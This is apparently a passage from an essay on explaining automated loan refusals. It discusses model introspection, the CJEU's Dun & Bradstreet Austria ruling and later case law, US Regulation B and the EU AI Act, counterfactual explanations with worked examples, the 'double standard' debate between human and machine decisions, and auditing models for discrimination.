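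Even if a model's choice and its report share a cause, the report may not be introspection in a strong sense. A model could store the fact that Macbeth wants low ceilings and use it both to choose and to report, without monitoring anything. Singh and colleagues would not count this as introspection, because they require the model to represent its internal state as its own. That requirement seems too strict for someone who wants an explanation. If changing the stored fact would change both the choice and the report, the report identifies a real cause of the choice, however the model arrived at it.

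The serious problem is a report that would stay the same if the cause it describes changed. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found such reports in models trained to describe signals inside themselves, such as the activation of a neuron. After training on correct answers, the models gave reports that matched the signals in normal use but mostly failed to change when researchers altered the signals directly. The reports had been correlated with the signals but mostly did not depend on them. Including such direct changes in the training largely fixed the problem.

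Plunkett and colleagues also trained their models on correct answers, so the rise from about 0.5 to about 0.75 might reflect better inference rather than better access. Preferences are different from the activation of one neuron, so the same failure may not occur. A researcher could test this by altering the part of the model that drives Macbeth's choices and asking again about ceilings. Even a correct answer would be about the model's settled preferences, and a particular choice might have depended on something else, such as the order of the options.

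Morris and colleagues propose a similar test for people. Subtle visual cues can change how much weight a person gives a property when making a choice, and a person with introspective access should be able to report the change. For example, a bank could print the debt figure in bold in half of an officer's practice files. If he then gave debt more weight in those files and said so, his usual ideas about himself could not explain the report, unless he had noticed the bold type and guessed its purpose.

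## What explanation is owed for a refused loan

A refused applicant can't run experiments like these on the officer or on the bank's network. She has to rely on what the bank tells her, and how much it must tell her depends on where she lives. The leading case in the European Union is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) about a phone contract.

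### A refusal over ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to tell her about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this information did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but D&B told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

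CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what D&B would have to disclose. The expert said D&B would have to give CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said D&B should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

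The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information D&B had given CK showed that her credit standing was very good, yet she had been refused because an assessment found her unfit to pay €10 a month. "Equal weighting" can hardly have been a faithful explanation of the refusal, however plausible it may have sounded, if it led to the opposite result.

### What the court required

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what this means, and in February 2025 it answered that people have a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result.

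The judges reasoned that people can't effectively contest such decisions, as the GDPR allows, without understanding the reasons for them. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, and let the person understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, so the formula on the expert's list would not have satisfied the court by itself. A company also can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

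The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation, but the CJEU did not require this. It pointed to her separate right to see the data about her, including the credit profile, and check that they are correct. Checking the data would reveal a wrong address or a missing payment, but not whether D&B had described its procedure truthfully.

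Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that a country can't settle the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, which the expert's list of scores might have contained. D&B therefore can't decide alone what to keep secret, but CK may have to trust an official who has seen the formula if she isn't allowed to see it herself.

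### Later rulings in Austria and Germany

The Austrian data protection authority (DSB) responded to the judgment within two weeks. In *Mitteilung der Datenschutzbehörde* (2025), a letter to the trade association for financial services, it said that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough. The explanation has to address the individual's case, and companies that fail to give one risk a fine. In a later decision, the DSB (2025) found violations in the case of a customer who had applied for electricity and gas. The supplier had sent the customer a welcome email and an email refusing the application on credit grounds within one minute.

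The right to an explanation exists only where there has been an automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The CJEU earlier held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company's choice depends heavily on it. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited what follows from this. A mail-order company looked up a man's score in 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain it. A lower court ruled for him because a bad score *could* lead such companies to refuse payment by instalments automatically. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this ruling in June 2026 because nobody had established that a company had made any particular decision about him.

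The regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, was more generous on a related point in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). It presumed that a business that pays for scores is guided by them, unless someone proves otherwise. This helps a person who knows about a refusal but can't prove that the score caused it. The presumption would not have helped the Austrian man, who first had to show that there had been a refusal.

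If the network alone refused the loan, the applicant could demand an explanation under the GDPR. This rule would not apply if an officer considered her file and made his own decision.

### The United States and the EU's AI Act

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state its specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The same rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score, but it doesn't have to explain how a reason counted against her. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

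The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose how to pick the main reasons for refusing a loan from a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. For example, if a bank's rule gives an applicant 4 points for her income and takes away 3 for her debt payments, the bank would compare each figure with the average for the group it chose.

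| | Income | Debts | Where she falls furthest short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 4 | −3 | |
| Average of those who just passed | 4.1 | −2 | Debts, by 1 point |
| Average of all applicants | 6 | −3.2 | Income, by 2 points |

One lender would list the applicant's debts first and another would list her income first, even though both applied the same rule to the same file. Neither would be lying, because they would be answering different contrastive questions, but the applicant would not know which question each had answered.

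The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the core changes concern how discrimination is proved, statements that discourage people from applying, and special lending programmes. The duty to state reasons is not among them.

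In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right that partly fills the gap left by the GDPR. It covers decisions that are based on the output of a "high-risk" system, such as one used for credit scoring, and that seriously affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so she is owed an explanation even if a loan officer made the decision relying on the network's score.

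The start date of this right is less clear. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that came into force a week earlier postponed the duties for credit-assessment systems to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until those rules apply.

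### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU suggested that a company could say how different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without requiring the company to reveal how its model works.

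Their method searches for the smallest change to the input that would produce the desired output. If x is the applicant's real data, x′ an altered version, f(x′) the model's score for that version, and y the score she needs, the program looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the altered score is far from the target, y. The other term, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to d, and the program keeps raising λ until the altered score is close enough to y.

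Wachter and colleagues measured the distance by adding up the changes in each input, after dividing each change by that input's usual spread:

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation. To find it for income, one takes the middle income among all applicants, measures how far each applicant's income is from it, and takes the middle of those distances. A $1,000 change in income therefore counts for less when applicants' incomes vary more.

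The applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,500 a month on her debts. Her score is 1, one point short of approval. Suppose the MAD is $2,000 for monthly income and $500 for monthly debt payments. Either of two changes would reverse the refusal.

| Change | New score | Change in thousands of dollars | Distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 4 to 5 | 5 − 2 × 1.5 = 2 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Debt payments from 1.5 to 1 | 4 − 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 |

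By this measure, the change to her income is smaller, so the program would find that one. With λ at 1, it would raise her income by only 0.75, to 1.75, and she would still be refused. With λ at 10, it would raise her income by 0.975, which is nearly enough. If the bank measured distance in plain dollars, the program would find the change to her debts instead. Both explanations are true, and which one she gets depends on how somebody chose to measure distance. Wachter and colleagues saw this problem and suggested giving people several counterfactuals.

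### Why a true explanation can be bad advice

Suppose the bank writes that she would have got the loan if she had earned $1,000 more. She finds a job that pays $1,000 more, but it is an hour away, so she borrows money for a car and now pays another $600 a month. Her score is now 5 − 2 × 2.1 = 0.8, lower than before. The letter was right about the model, but it described a change to her income alone, and taking the new job also raised her debt payments.

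Following advice about her debts could get her approved and still leave her worse off. If she stretches her existing loans over more years, her monthly payments might fall from 1.5 to 1. The network would then approve her, but she would pay more interest in total and be no better placed to take on another loan. The model predicts repayment from patterns in past records, and changing an input doesn't necessarily change the circumstances it reflected. The pneumonia models had the same weakness, since deleting "asthma" from a patient's record would not have made the patient healthier.

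Some counterfactuals are true but useless as advice, such as that an applicant would have got the loan if she were ten years older. A counterfactual also describes only the version of the network that the bank used to refuse her, and the bank may have retrained it by the time she has paid off her debts.

What the letter leaves out may matter more to an applicant who wants to contest the decision. Suppose another bank's model takes a point away from everyone who lives in a certain district, and she would have passed without this deduction. The bank could truthfully tell her that a higher income would have changed the result, without mentioning the district. A lender free to choose among several true counterfactuals can choose the one least likely to cause trouble. The bank should at least tell her every input the model used, which the CJEU's judgment seems to require for inputs that are personal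 data.

### Whether machines face a double standard

If a clerk at the phone company had refused CK on a hunch, the GDPR would not have entitled her to an explanation of the clerk's reasoning. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) think that people often ask more of machines than they could get from a person. Their first premise is that human decisions are opaque. They quote a researcher who says that a well-groomed young person has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one, and they note that people often misreport why they decided as they did. Their other premises are that we still accept ordinary reasons from people, usually a few sentences about the most important factor, and that decision tools do the same practical job. They conclude that a similar kind of explanation should be good enough for a machine.

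Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she is saving to buy a house, that reason is a better explanation than a description of her neurons, even though the description would contain more information. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they oppose the idea that a good explanation has to reveal a system's inner workings. They criticise a committee of the British House of Lords, which suggested in 2018 that the use of neural networks in decisions with a substantial effect on people's lives might have to wait until the networks could produce full explanations of their decisions.

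The CJEU's view on the form of an explanation is close to theirs, since the court asked for neither the formula nor every step. But it did ask for the principles actually applied, and the comparison with people gives no reason to drop that. If the officer says he refused the loan because of her debts when the real cause was her accent, most people would accept his answer, but only because they can't tell it is false. Asking more of officers would remove the double standard just as well. So I read the argument as a case for equal standards, which leaves open how high they should be.

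Muralidharan and Savulescu would drop the demand for a different reason. They argue that people who want to challenge a decision need it to be justifiable, not transparent. A justification is enough for an applicant who wants to argue that her debts are not too high for a loan of this size, but not for one who suspects that the bank refused her because of her district. Her debts might justify the refusal even if they did not cause it.

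Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard with two arguments. The first starts from a premise that Zerilli and colleagues share, that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that explanations in terms of design are sometimes necessary, and that engineers can give them for software far more often than anyone can for a brain. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people after the plane's software pushed its nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers need to know that the design relied on a single sensor, which had failed, and not just that the software "believed" the plane was climbing. The second argument is that people bear more responsibility for software because they can redesign it.

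The argument for design explanations works well for some refusals. If a scanner misread the applicant's payslip as $400 instead of $4,000, saying "the network believed she earned too little" would hide the scanner's error. The point about responsibility is weaker, since a bank also selects, trains and dismisses its loan officers. The argument also supports giving such explanations to investigators more than to applicants, who could do little with them.

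Their other argument concerns networks whose internal features match no human concept. A feature might multiply the seventh power of one pixel's value by the cube root of another's. Nobody can translate that into a belief, so the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommend isn't available, and only the design can be described. But a counterfactual doesn't need to attribute any beliefs to the network. Günther and Kasirzadeh grant that a counterfactual may be true, but object that it may not predict what the network does with other inputs. An applicant who asks about a single refusal may not need those predictions.

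Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people who give a reason commit themselves to it and then tend to act accordingly, partly because others criticise them if they don't. A separate program that explains a network has no such effect on the network. He cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, in which people who had explained why they chose a face they hadn't actually chosen went on to choose that face later. In another study, people accepted false feedback about their political views, and the change in their views was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

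If Peters is right, a loan officer who wrongly blames a woman's debts for her refusal may judge later applicants more strictly by their debts, making his explanation truer of him over time. If a program's explanation wrongly cites debts, it will stay wrong until somebody corrects it. This difference does little for the woman already refused, since Peters accepts that a commitment can't change the past. The officer could also apply his rule about debts consistently and still mark people down for their accents. Peters takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly live up to their stated reasons, but in lending this is weak evidence, because applicants never see each other's files.

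In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this makes it a mistake to ask more of them. He argues that the hidden parts of human decision-making are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and safe, while those of AI systems are varied and change quickly. For example, he says people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an AI system may be racist in new ways that are harder to detect.

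Banks know to watch for officers who dislike an accent, but few would think to look for a network that penalises nurses on night shifts. However, officers differ from one another, and the bank's three-parameter rule is more stable than any of them. Under Hill's own test, that rule would therefore face a lower standard than an officer. The test sensibly sorts decision-makers by how risky their hidden processes are, but machines aren't always riskier. That risk is also a better reason to test a system thoroughly than to write each applicant a longer letter.

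### Rerunning a model to look for discrimination

Testing a network for discrimination can be much easier than testing a person. Suppose a network uses each applicant's sex. An auditor takes 10,000 past applications, changes only that entry, and runs them again. If the network now approves 300 women it had refused, she knows which women were refused because of their sex. The recorded interviews could show only that an accent had affected some of the officers' refusals, not which ones.

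Most lenders would avoid giving a network the applicant's sex, in which case this test finds nothing. The network may still use something correlated with sex. Suppose 400 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men work part-time, and the network deducts points for part-time work. If the deduction causes half of the part-time workers in each group to be refused, 200 women and 50 men lose their loans because of it. An auditor can discover this by changing "part-time" to "full-time" and rerunning the applications, but only if she thinks to try it.

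Whether the result would prove discrimination is partly a legal question, and the answer in the United States has just changed. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a rule that looked neutral could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group more than others. The CFPB has removed that test, so a neutral criterion now breaches the regulation only if a lender intends it as a stand-in for something like sex or race. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) says the change took effect on 21 July 2026. It also notes that state laws and the federal law on housing have not changed, so the change matters most for credit cards, car finance and unsecured loans.

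The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing claims based on effects alone, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over the CFPB's amendment in October. Unless the organisations win, the 200 women could not rely on those numbers alone under Regulation B.

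They would also have to get the numbers. An applicant has only the decision on her own file, and she can't rerun the model because it sits on the bank's computers. She could apply again with a different income, but giving a false figure would be fraud. CK had a final court order in her favour and still received no further information from D&B.

Rerunning the model therefore helps applicants only if somebody with access does it for them. The bank could, but it may prefer not to know the result. In the EU, data protection authorities can demand whatever information they need from a company, and the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets already sends disputed material to them or to a court. An authority that obtained the model could change the district or the working hours in an applicant's file and see whether the output changes. It could also check the bank's letter to the applicant by making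 the change the letter describes and seeing whether the output becomes "approve".
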